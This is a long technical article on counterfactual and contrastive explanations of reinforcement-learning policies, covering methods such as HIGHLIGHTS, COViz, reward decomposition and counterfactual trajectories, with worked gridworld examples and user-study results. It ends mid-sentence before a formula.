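# Counterfactual Explanations of Reinforcement-Learning Policies: Alternative Trajectories, Policy Comparison and Tests of Faithfulness

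## What is a counterfactual explanation of a reinforcement-learning policy?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a game or a road, and receives rewards and penalties. It gradually learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions that earn a lot of reward in the long run. The policy is often a neural network, so an engineer can see which action it outputs but cannot tell why from the network's parameters.

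A counterfactual explanation gives the reason for an agent's action by comparing what the agent did with what it would have done, or what would have followed, if something had been different. For example, a self-driving car took the long route, but it would have taken the short one if that road had been open. Several kinds of things can be changed in the comparison, and each requires different methods.

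### One decision in a gridworld

Researchers usually describe the agent's problem as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after an action, a reward function, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action.

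*Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) illustrates the problem of explaining a reinforcement-learning agent with a gridworld, a board on which the agent moves one square at a time. The agent must pick up a key and carry it to the lock of the same colour. Some squares are ice, and stepping on one brings a small chance of a large penalty.

A simplified version, with invented numbers, uses a board with two rows of three squares. The agent starts in the bottom left corner with a blue key. The square to its right is ice, and the blue lock is just beyond it. The top row is clear. An extra square above the top left corner holds a red lock, which is useless to an agent with a blue key. A state consists of the agent's position and the colour of its key. Reaching the blue lock earns 10 and ends the episode, and each step onto the ice carries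 a 5% chance of losing 20.

A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions that results when a policy runs, and producing one is a rollout. The discounted return of a trajectory from time $t$ is

$$G_t = \sum_{i=t+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,i-t-1}\, r_i$$

where $r_i$ is the reward at step $i$ and $T$ is the last step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a lucky crossing of the ice returns $0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9$, and an unlucky one returns $-20 + 9 = -11$. The detour through the top row takes four moves and always returns $0.9^3 \times 10 = 7.29$.

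The Q-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the agent's expected return if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy $\pi$. For "right" it is $0.95 \times 9 + 0.05 \times (-11) = 8$, and for "up" it is 7.29, so a policy that maximises expected return goes right, onto the ice. The state value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from $s$ if the agent follows $\pi$ from the start, which here is also 8.

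### Fact, foil and cause

Somebody who watches the agent walk onto the ice may want to know why. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of what philosophers and psychologists have found about everyday explanation, argued that such a question has the form "why P rather than Q?", even when nobody mentions Q. Miller took over the philosopher Peter Lipton's names for the two: P, which happened, is the fact, and Q, which the questioner expected, is the foil. The foil decides what counts as an answer. If Elizabeth opened the door because she was hot, that is a good answer for someone who expected her to leave it closed. It is no answer for someone who expected her to turn on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain that too. (Some philosophers, as Miller noted, deny that every why-question has a hidden foil; a merely curious person may want the whole causal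 story.)

Under Lipton's difference condition, a good answer cites a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the history of the missing foil. Miller (2018) formally defined this condition in *Contrastive Explanation* and gave the example of an image classifier that has labelled a bird a crow. An explanation of why it is a crow and not a magpie should leave out the beak and feathers, which magpies also have, and cite the magpie's white colouring. In the gridworld, the 10 points at the lock don't explain "right" as against "up", because both routes collect them. The routes differ because one takes two moves longer and the other carries a 5% risk.

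That answer is a contrastive explanation because it compares the outcome with another outcome. A counterfactual explanation, in the strict sense, describes what would have happened if a cause had been different. For example, if the agent had been holding a red key, it would have gone up towards the red lock, so the blue key is part of the reason it went right. Miller's review uses "foil" for the hypothetical outcome and "counterfactual" for the hypothetical absence of a cause.

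Much of the literature does not separate contrastive from counterfactual explanations. *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations* (2023) treats counterfactual explanations as one kind of contrastive explanation. In 2018, van der Waa and colleagues published a method that runs the agent's policy and an alternative from the same state and compares the paths. Gajcin and Dusparic classified it as a contrastive explanation, while Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, classified it under counterfactual sequences. The confusion is understandable, because an action is both an outcome of the policy and a cause of what happens next. If "up" replaces "right", it is a foil to the agent's decision and also an altered cause whose effects can be simulated.

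A comparison case can also be something that really happened. Miller's formal account covers questions such as why two things turned out differently. One example is the question of why one driving policy brakes where another drives on.

### What the methods vary

Since the names are unreliable, it is more useful to sort the methods by what they change.

| What varies | Question | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
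| One action | What would have followed if the agent had done something else here? | A simulator that can start from this state, and the policy to carry on afterwards; Q-values alone if a number is enough |
| The starting situation | What would the agent do in a different state, or which similar state would have changed its choice? | A way to make new states (recorded data and a generative model, or a simulator) and to query the policy on them |
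| A sequence of states or actions | Which other course of events would have led to another decision or result? | A simulator that can return to an earlier state, and a search procedure |
| The whole policy | How would another policy behave, or how little must this one change to perform differently? | A second policy, or a way to train one, and an environment to run both |

The borders are soft. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TalkToAgent*, built a system in which language models turn an engineer's question into a call to an explanation tool, and tried it on an agent that controls the pumps of four connected water tanks. Users can replace an action at one moment, but they can also hold the replacement for an interval, which already makes it a sequence. They can ask for "more conservative" behaviour, and the system then reshapes the agent's whole series of actions:

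$$a_t^{\text{new}} = a_{t-1}^{\text{new}} + \alpha\,(a_t^{\text{prev}} - a_{t-1}^{\text{new}})$$

Here $a_t^{\text{prev}}$ is the original action at time $t$. A value of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 makes the pumps change gradually, and a value above 1 exaggerates every change. The result shows how gentler pumping would have affected the water levels, but not what an agent trained to be cautious would have chosen, because that agent would follow a different policy. To examine a different policy, the system writes a new controller as program code, such as a simple on-off rule, and runs it in the simulator.

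Another way to vary the whole policy is to look for the nearest policy with a given property. *BXRL* (2026) describes one such method, COUNTERPOL (Deshmukh and colleagues, 2023), which looks for the smallest change to a policy that would bring its expected return to a chosen target.

Generating counterfactuals with a simulator requires starting it from intermediate states, but many simulators only run forward from a fixed start. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) released a software library of four counterfactual methods and tested it on a simulated bike-sharing scheme, where an agent moves bikes between five stations. Before they could generate explanations, they had to write a function that puts the simulator into an arbitrary intermediate state. Working out what would have happened in one particular past episode,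 with the same chance events, also requires a structural causal model, in which each outcome is a fixed function of its causes and a hidden random term.

Research on counterfactual explanations and policy comparison is a small part of explainable reinforcement learning. Saulières's survey, first posted in July 2025 and published in October 2026, covers more than 250 papers up to 2024. Saulières counted six works on counterfactual sequences, five on counterfactual states and two on comparing policies, compared with 32 on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced an action. These counts depend on how papers are categorized. For example, a 2024 method by Amitai and colleagues that shows what would have followed another action is classed as an explanation by expected outcome. Even a more generous count would leave the area small. Only 55 of the 238 papers that Saulières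 placed squarely within explainable reinforcement learning compare their explanations with those of another such method.

### Why methods for classifiers do not carry over

Counterfactual explanations are much more common for classifiers, which make a single prediction from a single input. The standard example is a rejected loan application: what would the applicant have to change for the model to approve it? In 2017 Wachter and colleagues proposed to find the answer by minimising

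$$L = \lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

where $x$ is the original application, $x'$ the altered one, $f$ the classifier and $y'$ the desired output. The first term pushes the altered application towards approval, the second keeps it close to the original, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. Many later methods add terms to this recipe, for example to change as few features as possible or to stay near realistic data.

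A policy also maps an input to an output, so the same method can be used to look for the smallest change to the state that changes the action. Early methods for reinforcement learning did roughly this, but Gajcin and Dusparic devote most of their review to arguing that it is not enough.

Part of the difficulty is that an action can depend on the past and the future, as when the agent on the gridworld goes right because of a key it picked up earlier and a lock it has yet to reach. Changing the present state can reveal the role of the key, but the description of one square doesn't include what the agent is heading for. Gajcin and Dusparic therefore broadened the definition of a counterfactual. The change may be to a state feature, the agent's goal, its preference between objectives, an outside event, or the social expectations it works under, and the result may be a different action, plan or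 entire policy. These combinations give fifteen kinds of counterfactual, of which the methods they reviewed covered only one, a changed feature that leads to a changed action. AIhub's *Counterfactual explanations for reinforcement learning* (2022), an interview with Gajcin, describes a car that fails to slow down and crashes. The useful explanation may be that a car with a stronger preference for safety over speed would have braked, which can't be found by editing the camera image.

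Chance can also make a counterfactual misleading. The agent's choice on the gridworld carries a 5% chance of a penalty, so a single rollout might return −11, while the detour reliably returns 7.29. Anyone who saw only those two trajectories would conclude that the agent had chosen badly, although its choice has a higher average return. Gajcin and Dusparic proposed that a search for counterfactuals should prefer situations that the agent's actions bring about reliably.

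Sequential tasks also raise the problem of reachability. A method that explains loan decisions can compare applications by their features and treat a similar application as one the applicant could plausibly submit. In a sequential task, the rules of the environment determine which states can be reached from which, so two states that look almost the same may be many steps apart or have no path between them. Gajcin and Dusparic showed this in chess by using FACE, a method made for classifiers, to find a position in which a certain move would be best. The resulting position closely resembled the original, but no legal sequence of moves led from one to the other.

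The gridworld has the same problem. The "blue key" and "red key" states differ in a single feature, but if the rules forbid swapping keys, an agent with the blue key can never reach the red-key state. It would have needed a different past to be there. I think whether that ruins the explanation depends on whether the questioner wants to know what might have been, which psychologists call a counterfactual, or what could still be, which they call a prefactual. The difference hardly matters to the algorithm for a loan applicant, but for an agent the two need separate searches, from an earlier state for a counterfactual and from the present state for a prefactual.

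Finally, a classifier's training data can stand in for the set of realistic inputs, but an agent that learns by acting has no such dataset. One can collect states from rollouts, but most will be states the policy visits while pursuing its current goal, so they are poor evidence of what it would do under a different one.

In the bike-sharing test, three of the four methods search through states that the simulator can reach. The fourth, GANterfactual-RL, learns from recorded data to turn a state into a similar one in which the policy would choose a different action. Gajcin and colleagues checked whether the resulting states obeyed basic constraints, such as no station holding more bikes than it has room for. All the states found by searching passed, as expected of states taken from the simulator, but only 82% of the generated ones did. GANterfactual-RL needed more than half a day of training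 and then produced each answer in under a millisecond, whereas the searches took between 35 and 191 seconds per answer. The 82% figure is probably higher than the share of generated states that are reachable, since a state can respect every station's capacity and still be one that the system would never get into.

### Which decisions are worth asking about

The explanations discussed so far are local, meaning that each explains a single decision the user already has in mind. A person who has never seen the agent act may first need a global explanation, which conveys the policy's behaviour as a whole. A common form is the policy summary, a small set of clips or states chosen to show how the agent behaves.

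The best-known method is HIGHLIGHTS, which Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, modelled on the reels that sports scouts watch. It scores each state by the gap between the best and the worst available action:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q^\pi(s,a) - \min_a Q^\pi(s,a)$$

A large gap means that a mistake in that state would have serious consequences. The algorithm runs the agent in simulation and keeps a short list of the highest-scoring states it has encountered. When a new state scores higher than the lowest-scoring state on the list, it replaces that state. The user sees a clip for each state on the final list, because a single frame gives too little context. Amir and Amir compared seeing one frame to watching a self-driving car for a single second. In their experiments, a summary had five clips. Each clip lasted 40 steps, including ten after the important state, and a minimum spacing kept the clips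 from overlapping. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new state with the most similar one already on the list, so that the summary does not fill up with near-identical clips.

Amir and Amir tested the summaries with three Pac-Man agents trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. In the first experiment, 40 people watched summaries of two agents at a time and picked the one they would want to play for them. The odds of picking the better agent were about twelve times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with clips from the start of play, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The advantage over random clips was statistically significant only for the medium-difficulty pair, the 400-game agent against the 2,000-game one. In a second experiment with 48 people, the advantage over random clips was clearer, and HIGHLIGHTS-DIV did better than plain HIGHLIGHTS on the hardest pair. Participants in that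 experiment chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but they were no more confident. This suggests that how convincing a summary feels (its plausibility) is a weak guide to how well it reflects the policy (its faithfulness).

In the gridworld, HIGHLIGHTS would rank the obvious last step above the agent's one real choice. That choice comes at the starting square, where the gap is $8 - 7.29 = 0.71$. On the ice, with the lock one step ahead, going right is worth 10 and turning back is worth $0.9 \times 8 = 7.2$, so the gap is 2.8. The cause, which Amir and Amir acknowledged, is that the formula depends on the worst action, even though a competent agent would never consider it. They also warned that the Q-values are the agent's own estimates, and that a poorly trained agent may not recognise the moments that matter.

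The method is still used. *From Actions to Words* (2025) used it as the baseline in a user study, and Gajcin and colleagues drew on it to choose 100 of the 306 states in the bike-sharing test for which to generate counterfactuals. It is less suited to choosing between agents. Amitai and Amir (2021), in *I Don't Think So*, pointed out that two agents may act alike in the states with the largest gaps, and so have similar reels, yet differ greatly in overall ability. They instead showed people the disagreement states, where the two policies choose different actions.

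## What would have happened if the agent had chosen another action?

The direct way to find out is to set a simulator to the state where the agent made its choice, force another action, and let the policy continue from there. A user can then compare this counterfactual trajectory with what the agent did. Someone has to decide which action to force, for how long, and how to compare the two trajectories, and these decisions strongly affect what the user learns.

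### Turning a question into a policy

A user's foil is often longer than one action. Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, used a gridworld in which an agent walks from the bottom left corner to a goal at the top right while avoiding traps, a forest and a monster that starts to chase it in one part of the board. A user might ask why the agent goes up and then right, instead of going right until it hits a wall and then up. Forcing the agent to take one different action would not produce the second route.

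Their method turns the question into a second policy. It rewards the agent with a bonus for taking the actions in the question, learns a set of Q-values $Q_I$ from these bonuses, and adds them to the Q-values $Q_t$ that the agent already has:

$$Q_f(s,a) = Q_t(s,a) + Q_I(s,a)$$

The agent then chooses its actions from $Q_f$ as usual. In the gridworld with the ice, "right" was worth 8 and "up" was worth 7.29, so a bonus of more than 0.71 for "up" would send the agent through the top row.

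The bonus fades with distance from the state $s_t$ in which the question arose. Each simulated state $s_i$ gets the weight

$$w(s_i, s_t) = e^{-\left(d(s_i,\,s_t)/\sigma\right)^2}$$

where $d$ is the distance between the two states and $\sigma$ sets how far the user's request reaches. At a distance of $\sigma$ the weight is 0.37, and at $3\sigma$ it is about 0.0001, so by then the agent is following its learned policy again. (The printed formula for the size of the bonus takes the immediate reward of the foil action minus that of the learned action. This is negative whenever the foil pays less, so the two terms are probably in the wrong order.)

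Van der Waa and colleagues preferred this to forcing the route because the agent still chooses its own actions. It can take a different action if that leads to more chances of doing what the user asked. The drawback is that the user may see a slightly different route from the one they asked about.

The environment's transition function, or a learned model of it, then generates the most probable trajectory under each policy. Classifiers translate the states and actions into terms such as "next to the forest" or "in a trap", and the explanation reports the differences. It can list only what is unique to the agent's own route, or what is unique to either route. If the monster catches the agent only on the foil route, the first kind of list leaves out the monster, which is the best reason for not going that way.

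In a survey, 82 people read pairs of example explanations for this board and picked the one that better helped them understand the agent. They tended to prefer explanations of the agent's whole strategy to explanations of one action, and they liked having plenty of information. As van der Waa and colleagues pointed out, the board is so simple that the best next action was usually obvious, which may have made explanations of a single action seem trivial. The survey measured only preferences, and participants weren't asked to predict what the agent would do next.

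### Naming the reward behind the difference

A list of consequences doesn't show which of them influenced the agent's choice. *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an agent that goes down around a wall even though the route above it looks shorter. The upper route passes a staircase that the agent could fall down. The agent's Q-values show only that "down" is worth more, without separating the danger of the stairs from the reward at the goal.

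Their remedy is to train an extra network, called an influence predictor, for each kind of reward. The predictors learn from the same experience as the agent but don't affect its behaviour. The predictor for rewards of kind $c$ learns

$$U_c(s_t,a_t) = |r^{c}_{t+1}| + \gamma \max_{a'} U_c(s_{t+1},a')$$

The absolute value turns a penalty into a positive number, so the stairs predictor's output rises as the agent gets closer to the stairs. Because of the maximum, the predictor scores each state as if the agent were about to head for the stairs. It therefore measures how close and how large a danger is, so a route can score high even if the agent would never fall.

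When a user proposes another action or sequence of actions, the system simulates the agent's trajectory and the alternative, and averages each predictor's output along each. It then uses a template to state the differences in a sentence, for example that the way up passes close to the stairs.

The main user study had 81 participants in four groups of about 20. They watched an agent that had to reach a green square while avoiding one kind of coloured shape, and predicted three times whether it would go up or down. In the first round, the experimenters decided which shape was dangerous only after each participant had chosen, so that everyone was wrong and had something to learn. In the next two rounds, 86% of those who had read Experiential Explanations got both predictions right, compared with 67% of those who saw the average Q-values of the two routes, 63% of those who saw a heatmap of state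 values, and 55% of those who saw only the correct answer. Only the difference between 86% and 55% was statistically significant.

The comparison also favoured the new method because its explanations named the dangerous shape, which almost told people the later answers. With the Q-values and the heatmap, people had to work out which shape was dangerous. The study is good evidence that naming the source of a penalty helps people predict an agent, but it can't show how much the simulated alternative contributed.

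The predictors are separate networks, so they could also be wrong about the agent. To check, Alabdulkarim and colleagues subtracted the negative predictor's output from the positive predictor's for each action and picked the action with the largest difference. This action matched the agent's 72% of the time. Agreement rose to 83% in states where at least one influence was above 0.1, and to more than 90% at stricter thresholds.

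Some of the mismatch may come from the discount factors, which were 0.99 for the agent and 0.5 for the predictors. A reward ten steps away keeps 90% of its value at 0.99 but only 0.1% at 0.5, so the predictors give far less weight to later rewards than the policy they are meant to explain.

In Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, the system used 15 predictors for events such as collecting wood or losing health. Their combined output differed from the agent's estimate of state value by an average of 3.13% over nine runs. That is close, but the explanations depend on the individual predictors, whose errors can cancel out when they are added together.

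### How COViz works

Another option is to show people the two trajectories and let them draw their own conclusions. Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, built a system called COViz that does this for an agent driving on a multi-lane highway. The agent can move left or right, speed up, slow down or do nothing. The algorithm has five steps:

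1. Run the agent, and in each state note its preferred action and its second-best action.
2. Save the state, force the second-best action, and return control to the policy until $k$ steps have passed. The studies used $k = 7$.
3. Restore the saved state, take the preferred action, and do the same in the next state, until the simulation ends.
4. After 200 simulations, pair each counterfactual trajectory with the one the agent really followed from the same state.
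5. Rank the pairs and show the user the top four, leaving out pairs that overlap too much.

In the resulting videos, a red rectangle splits off from the agent's green car and drives the alternative route.

Amitai and colleagues chose the second-best action because it is the most likely alternative from the agent's point of view, but it may not be the one the user wonders about. If someone wants to know why the car didn't brake, a clip of it changing lanes doesn't answer the question. The algorithm can also accept the worst action or one that the user picks, but the studies did not test those options.

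The ranking uses last-state importance, a score that Amitai and Amir had introduced for comparing two different agents:

$$Im(s_i) = \left|V(s^{p}_{i+k}) - V(s^{q}_{i+k})\right|$$

Here $s^{p}_{i+k}$ is the state the agent reaches $k$ steps after its own choice, and $s^{q}_{i+k}$ is the state it reaches $k$ steps after the foil. As a small example shows, the score only sometimes estimates what the agent would lose by choosing the foil, although Amitai and colleagues describe it that way.

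### A corridor with the goal five steps away

Suppose an agent stands in a corridor, five steps from a goal. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.9, so a state $d$ steps from the goal has value $0.9^{\,d-1}$. The agent's policy is to walk to the goal, and the foil is to take one step back first. The forced step counts as the first of the $k$ steps.

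| $k$ | Value where the agent ends up | Value where the foil ends up | Last-state importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.729 | 0.590 | 0.139 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.171 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0 (episode over) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 0 (episode over) | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 (episode over) | 0 (episode over) | 0 |

At $k = 3$ the agent is two steps from the goal and the foil is four steps away, so the score is 0.171. At $k = 7$ both have arrived and nothing more can happen, so the score is 0. In between, the score rises sharply but misleadingly. The agent has already collected its reward, so its end state has a value of 0, while the slower foil still has the reward ahead of it. Because the score is an absolute value, it doesn't show that the foil's end state now looks better.

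Stepping back actually lowers the return by 0.125 for every $k$, because going straight to the goal returns $0.9^4 = 0.656$ and stepping back first returns $0.9^6 = 0.531$. One could get this figure at every $k$ by adding the discounted rewards along each trajectory to the value of its end state, discounted by $\gamma^k$, and subtracting one total from the other. But that difference is just the gap between the two Q-values, which turned out to be a poor way to choose clips, as explained below.

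Last-state importance is better understood as a measure of how differently two trajectories end within a chosen window. The driving agents trained in episodes of up to 80 steps, so a seven-step window would rarely reach the end of an episode unless the car crashed. The agents also earned rewards continually, such as for staying in the right-hand lane, and the score excludes those earned within the window. Amitai and colleagues chose the number of steps, $k$, to suit the highway. It must be large enough for a difference to appear, but small enough that later decisions don't obscure the effect of the one in question.

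### What people learned from the videos

The two user studies tested whether people could work out what an agent had learned to prioritize. Amitai and colleagues trained three driving agents with rewards that gave them different priorities. The first earned a reward of 8 for being in the right-hand lane, 3 for changing lanes and 1 for driving fast. Participants watched four scenarios for each agent and then answered questions such as whether it gave higher priority to high speed or to changing lanes.

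The studies compared COViz with reward decomposition, which splits each Q-value into one part for each kind of reward and shows the parts as bars. In the gridworld with the ice, the Q-value of 8 for "right" would split into 9 for reaching the lock and −1 for the risk of the penalty, while "up" would have 7.29 for the lock and 0 for the ice. Unlike the output of influence predictors, these parts come from the agent's own network, which learns a separate Q-value for each kind of reward. The agent chooses the action with the highest sum.

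| Explanation | Share correct, study 1 (115 people) | Share correct, study 2 (49 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Summary clips alone | 0.31 | Not included |
| COViz | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Reward decomposition | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| COViz with reward decomposition | 0.64 | 0.63 |

These participant counts are after exclusions. Each person saw one kind of explanation in study 1 and all three in study 2, where the combination always came last, so practice may have improved its results. In both studies, the combination did significantly better than either method alone, and COViz and reward decomposition did not differ significantly.

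Amitai and colleagues concluded that each method on its own was better than random, although the scores were below 0.5. The questions compared two rewards but had three possible answers, so random guessing would get a third of them right. In an earlier report on the method, *Explaining Agent Preferences & Behavior*, Septon, Amitai and Amir (2023) wrote that participants could also judge the agent indifferent between the two rewards. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) used the same highway rewards and the same kind of third answer in their survey for *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*.

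Participants who saw only summary clips scored no better than the chance level of 0.33, and those who saw either COViz or reward decomposition scored slightly better. But the third answer was never correct, because none of the three agents had two equal rewards among those in the questions. A participant who ruled it out from the start and guessed between the other two would score 0.5 on average. Participants scored below 0.5 with either explanation alone and above it with both.

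People can also do worse than guessing if an agent's behaviour suggests the wrong motive. In the 2022 study, one agent earned 8 for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. Participants who watched videos without reward bars ranked these two correctly 18% or 26% of the time, depending on how the researchers selected the clips. A fast car in traffic has to change lanes often to overtake, so the mistake is understandable.

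The success of the combination suggests that the bars and the videos supply different information. The bars show the size of each expected reward, and the videos show what the agent would do to get it. However, the paper describes the combined version as having reward bars for both actions, while the version with bars alone may have had them only for the action the agent chose. If so, part of the improvement could come from comparing the two sets of bars rather than from the videos. Testing a group that saw both sets of bars and no video would show whether it does.

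Septon and colleagues noted that their task also suited reward decomposition, since the questions were about the agent's rewards and the bars directly show expected rewards. Results might differ if participants had to predict the car's next move or spot a dangerous habit. Participants also did not necessarily like the explanations that helped them, and 26 of the 49 in study 2 ranked the combination last.

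### When the agent undoes the change

The main weakness of COViz is that it forces only one action. The policy then takes over and may steer the agent straight back to its original route. For example, a car forced one lane to the left can move back a moment later, so the two trajectories end up nearly the same. The user then learns little about why the agent preferred its original route.

Amitai and colleagues tried selecting clips by the gap between Q-values, as HIGHLIGHTS does. A large gap means that the agent has a strong reason to return to its preferred path, and on the highway it usually could, so the counterfactual trajectories were almost identical to the real ones. The states ranked most important by this measure therefore made the least informative videos. Quick recovery also suggests that the agent lost little reward beyond the few steps before it returned, or that the network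 overestimated the loss.

Whether forcing one action is enough to show a difference depends on the environment. It is enough at a cliff, because a step off can't be undone. On the highway, last-state importance avoids the worst cases by selecting pairs of trajectories that still differ after seven steps, so the studies used clips in which the forced action had a visible effect. In a separate experiment, Amitai and colleagues selected states according to how often the agent encountered them. COViz, reward decomposition and the combination of the two helped about equally when the states were informative. With uninformative states, people did worse than chance when given COViz or reward decomposition alone, and only the combination still helped.

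To address this, Amitai and colleagues proposed forcing a whole sequence of actions. Van der Waa and colleagues had already done something similar in 2018 with their fading bonus, and Experiential Explanations lets users specify a sequence. A longer sequence gives the effects of the alternative time to appear, but whoever sets the length also decides how bad the alternative will look. If the agent in the corridor has to take two steps back before it can turn around, the alternative goes from being 0.125 worse to 0.226 worse, and with three steps it is 0.307 worse, even though the agent's original decision is the same in each case.

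The problem is worse where actions are continuous, such as the angle of a steering wheel, because there is no natural second-best action. An angle that differs from the best one by a hundredth of a degree has almost the same effect. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) replaces the hand-picked foil with an optimisation that searches for small changes to the observed actions that would have led to a better outcome. This shows how the agent could have improved, but not what would have happened if it had taken the action a user had in mind.

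### Letting users ask in their own words

TalkToAgent, the system for the four water tanks, can hold an action for longer than one decision. In one test, Kim and colleagues asked what would happen if the first pump's voltage were 2.5. The system held it there from 4,000 to 4,200 seconds, or ten decisions in a row, and then returned control to the policy. That is long enough to affect the water levels even if the policy would have reversed a single change at once.

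A user can also ask for "opposite" behaviour. The system then mirrors the agent's actions around their starting value:

$$a_t^{\text{new}} = a_0^{\text{prev}} + \alpha\,(a_t^{\text{prev}} - a_0^{\text{prev}})$$

with a negative $\alpha$. Kim and colleagues used this to examine a strange feature of the agent's control, in which the water in one tank first moved away from its target before moving towards it. With the opposite actions, this happened less in that tank but more in the other tank that the agent was trying to control, and the overall result was worse. The comparison reveals a trade-off that a user who watched only the first tank would miss.

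Kim and colleagues wrote 90 user questions to test whether their system's language model passed each one to the right explanation tool. GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, did so 97.5% of the time with a few examples in its instructions and 96.6% without them. The smallest model they tried did so 88.7% of the time with examples and 85.0% without. Most mistakes involved requests that more than one tool could handle, such as keeping the same action.

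Questions about a different policy are riskier because the code the language model writes for the new controller may be wrong. A second model checks whether the code does what the user asked, and a third diagnoses any errors. The diagnosis reduced the number of both attempts and failures. Without it, the system often repeated the same error.

These tests measured whether the system carried out a request correctly. Kim and colleagues did not study whether its answers helped anyone understand the agent. A word like "conservative" also has no single correct translation. The system might reasonably set $\alpha$ to 0.3 or 0.6, and these values would give different trajectories and perhaps different impressions of the agent's choice. Users can deal with this by asking for a particular value, as Kim and colleagues did in one example, but only those who know about the setting will think to do so.

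### Does a worse alternative explain the choice?

One way to answer the user's question is to show that the simulated alternative did worse. Clifford F, Jay and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to whole trajectories in *Know your Trajectory*. They collected good and bad trajectories from throughout an agent's training. They scored each state by multiplying its HIGHLIGHTS gap by $|V(s)/V(s_{\text{final}})|$, which is meant to measure how close the agent is to its goal. They ranked the trajectories by average score and, from the top few, picked the one with the best outcome. At each state in that trajectory, they made the agent take a different action from the one it had taken, then let the policy finish the episode.

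They tried this on two standard control tasks. In Acrobot, where the agent has to swing up a two-part pendulum, every deviation took longer than the original trajectory. In LunarLander, where it has to land a spacecraft, every deviation earned less reward. When they picked the trajectory with the HIGHLIGHTS gap alone, some deviations did better than the original. The new score was also better at finding successful landings. Its top five trajectories in LunarLander earned an average reward of 207 in 319 steps, while the top five by the gap alone earned 117 and ran to the limit of 1,000 steps.

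Clifford F and colleagues took the failure of the deviations as a strong explanation of why the agent followed its path, but they had picked that path for its good outcome. If luck contributed to that outcome, most reruns would do worse, whichever action they started with. A fair comparison would also rerun the policy from the same states without forbidding any actions. If those reruns also fell short of the original, forbidding actions could not explain all of the deviations' shortfall.

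Even a fair comparison would show only that the path was good. This is useful, especially to someone deciding whether to deploy the agent, but an agent can take a good path for a bad reason. Suppose the agent in the gridworld with the ice has learned to go right in every state. Going up from the start still does worse on average, so the check succeeds even though the lock and the ice had nothing to do with the agent's choice.

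The check can also fail when a good explanation exists. Suppose another agent badly overestimates the danger of the ice and puts the chance of a penalty at 50%. It estimates that going right is worth $9 - 10 = -1$, so it takes the detour. Forcing it to go right would produce a better average return, so the check would not explain the detour. Clifford F and colleagues regarded such cases as confusing or incorrect explanations, and took them as a sign that the ranking had picked the wrong trajectory. But they may be the most valuable cases for an engineer, because they reveal a mistake in the policy. Reward decomposition would help to locate the mistake, because the bar for the ice would be at −10 when it should be at −1.

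## How does the agent behave in situations it does not normally reach?

The comparisons so far all begin in a state that the agent reached by following its own policy, so they reveal little about what it would do if someone started it elsewhere. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) gives the example of a corridor of seven squares, where an agent must fetch a key at one end and open a door at the other. The agent always starts near the key. It can see both its position and whether it has the key, but once it has learned the task, it never enters the far part of the corridor without the key, so it can stop checking whether it has it. If someone then starts it at the far end without the key, it heads for the door anyway and gets no reward.

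A more careful agent that did check for the key would take the same path from the usual start. A viewer watching clips of the two agents could not tell them apart, even if a method such as HIGHLIGHTS picked out the most important moments.

### How habits form

Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, explained why training encourages such shortcuts. As an agent settles on a policy, it sees the same states again and again. Some features of those states then predict the reward only because the agent always takes the same paths. They called this policy confounding.

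Suau and colleagues trained agents in a maze where the agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and must walk to the goal of that colour at the far end. The agent can remember the signal, but it doesn't need to. If it always takes the upper row after green and the lower row after purple, it can tell from its position which goal to choose. After training, the researchers added ice in the middle of the maze, which made the agents slip from one row to the other. Their average return fell because they could no longer pick the right goal. The agents could have walked into the other row in the original maze too, so the ice only put them in a situation that was already possible but unusual.

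Agents don't always form these habits. In three simple environments, Suau found that agents trained with Q-values failed when they were off their usual paths, while agents trained with the advantage function, $Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$, coped better. A user who sees only the usual paths cannot tell which kind of agent it is. Clifford F and colleagues had a related problem with their method, which ranks whole trajectories. Most trajectories of a fully trained agent were nearly identical in quality, so ranking them offered less insight.

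### Steering the agent to a new starting point

In the workshop paper *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021) proposed showing people how an agent behaves in unfamiliar states. The agent's policy runs in the training environment until a randomly chosen moment. A separate exploration policy then takes control for a fixed number of steps and steers the agent to a state it rarely or never visits. Frost and colleagues call this a counterfactual state. The agent's own policy then takes over again, and the user watches what happens.

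The aim is for the clips to resemble what the agent will do after deployment. If $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the agent's policy and $\phi$ for those of the exploration policy, the goal is

$$p^{\text{expl}}(\tau \mid \phi, \theta) \approx p^{\text{test}}(\tau \mid \theta)$$

The left side is the probability of a trajectory $\tau$ when the exploration policy has chosen the starting state, and the right side is its probability in the test environment. If both environments work in the same way, it is enough to match the starting states, because the same policy then does the rest:

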